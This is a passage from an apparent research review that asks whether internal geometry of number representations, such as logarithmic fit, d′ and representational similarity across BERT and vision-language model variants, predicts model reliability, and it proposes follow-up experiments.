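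Fu and colleagues probed each layer for the number of objects and also measured number geometry using only text. They gave each model's language component the sentence "The number is *n*" for every number from 1 to 100, took the hidden states at layer 12, and found the direction in which these varied most. They then measured how well a logarithmic curve fit the numbers' positions along that direction.

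| Model | Counting accuracy | Logarithmic fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-8B | 83.97% | 0.947 |
| Qwen3VL-4B | 77.73% | 0.932 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.21% | 0.949 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.28% | 0.954 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 27.24% | 0.285 |
| CLIP | 20.39% | 0.166 |
| InternVL3-1B | 15.56% | 0.844 |

Fu and colleagues say the two measures follow a broadly similar trend. But the rank correlation across the seven models is about 0.57, and it would have to be about 0.79 to be statistically significant.

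The positive correlation comes entirely from the gap between the strong and weak groups. Among the four strongest models, the ranking by logarithmic fit is nearly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.8, and LLaVA-OneVision has the best fit but the lowest accuracy. Among the three weakest, the correlation is −0.5. Neither figure means much with so few models, but logarithmic fit doesn't help to rank models within either group. In Cacioli's comparison of three language models, Qwen also had the weakest logarithmic fit and the best accuracy.

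The choice of layer 12 may have affected the ranking. Layer 12 is a third of the way through the language components of the two Qwen3VL models, which have 36 layers, and 43% of the way through those of LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3-8B, which have 28. Among the four strongest models, the two measured at greater relative depth have the better fits, so the reversed order could reflect depth. In CLIP, layer 12 is the last layer of the text component, and number probes often do badly at the last layer.

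The study can't show whether number geometry helps predict reliability beyond what accuracy already predicts, because counting accuracy is the only outcome it measures. It also compares the geometry of written numerals with behaviour on pictures. A low score could come from the vision component even if the language component represents numbers perfectly.

### A hundred versions of BERT

An internal measure would be most useful for models that look equally good on ordinary tests but behave differently on new data. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) set a challenge of this kind using 100 versions of a medium-sized BERT model, made by combining ten random starts for pretraining with ten for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed significantly in accuracy on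 two out-of-distribution tests, one involving antonyms and the other numbers.

Ding and colleagues compared each version's hidden states with those of the version that did best on the test. If internal similarity predicts reliability, the versions most like the best one should also be more accurate. All three similarity measures correlated with out-of-distribution accuracy in an easier test, where only the random start for fine-tuning varied, but none correlated strongly in the harder challenge.

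Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, returned to the challenge with a new measure that combines the geometry of several layers before comparing two models. They report two rank correlations for each result, and the larger ones are:

| Similarity measure | Antonym test | Number test |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| CKA | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| PWCCA, based on correlated directions | 0.20 | 0.03 |
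| CKA combined over several layers | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Combining layers helped, but even a rank correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about 17% of the variation in ranks. The number test, which is the most closely related to number precision, had the lowest correlations. The 100 versions also share just ten initial training runs, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent models would.

Khandait and Gerken also tested whether pairs of models with more similar hidden states had more similar accuracy. The models in each pair had the same design and differed only in their random starts. For BERT, the correlation was −0.23 with RSA and −0.06 with CKA. For SmolLM2, a larger model that generates text, it was 0.39 with RSA and 0.48 with CKA. Their combined measure reached 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2. However, they used five layers spread across BERT and three later layers of SmolLM2,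 and chose different layers to predict other outcomes, so some of the gain may come from this freedom to choose layers.

These results don't test precision directly. To use similarity, a researcher has to know which model is the most reliable, but they can measure d′ in one model without testing any others.

### Predicting failures within one model

Researchers can work around the shortage of independent models by predicting which questions a single model will get wrong. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions that combine several concepts. For example, asking for the capital of Spain in Spanish combines a fact with a language.

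Lu and colleagues estimated directions in the hidden states for each concept separately, then measured the angles between them. The model usually combined two concepts correctly when their directions were almost at right angles, and made more mistakes when the directions were closer together. Lu and colleagues think this happens because the two signals interfere with each other. The method worked in small models trained on artificial commands, and in larger language models answering multi-step questions or recalling facts in several languages. It ranked the combinations by difficulty before the model had answered any of them.

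A similar experiment with numbers would be fairly easy to run. A researcher could measure d′ for several hundred pairs of numbers in one open-weight model and check whether the model makes more mistakes on pairs with a low d′. The baseline would predict mistakes from the ratio of the two numbers, their lengths and their shared digits, since anyone can compute these without examining hidden states. The pairs would still not be fully independent, because many of them would share a number, so the researcher should hold out some numbers entirely, rather than individual pairs, when testing the predictions.

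Such an experiment would show whether d′ contains any information about failures that the question itself doesn't. It couldn't show whether a more precise model is more reliable than a less precise one, but if d′ can't predict errors within a model, there is less reason to expect it to predict differences in reliability between models.

### Models that remain untested

The best evidence that an internal measure can predict an outcome better than accuracy does comes from image classifiers, where the outcome was transfer to new categories. Chou and colleagues name language models as a possible next step. Yadav included language models, but the ones that generate text have at most about 3 billion parameters, and the study did not measure their accuracy. The BERT versions are much smaller. The models in *NumerosityVLM* and in the study by Yuchi and colleagues have at most about 8 billion parameters.

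Larger open-weight models are available for this test. Wu and colleagues examined number neurons in models with up to 72 billion parameters but did not compare precision with reliability. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, would need separate checks because different sentences can activate different parts of the network.

Models that reason at length before answering are another important gap. Such a model can write down intermediate results and check them, so an imprecise hidden state for a number in the question may matter less. The precision with which it represents the numbers in its own reasoning might matter more, and those numbers change from one attempt to the next. Researchers would have to measure d′ for those numbers too, and test each model with its reasoning switched on and off.

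Most researchers will have to use open-weight models. They could easily find 86 of these for a test, but many would be closely related or fine-tuned copies of one another. Finding 86 independent models would be much harder, so the first realistic studies will probably be able to detect only a large benefit from measuring precision.
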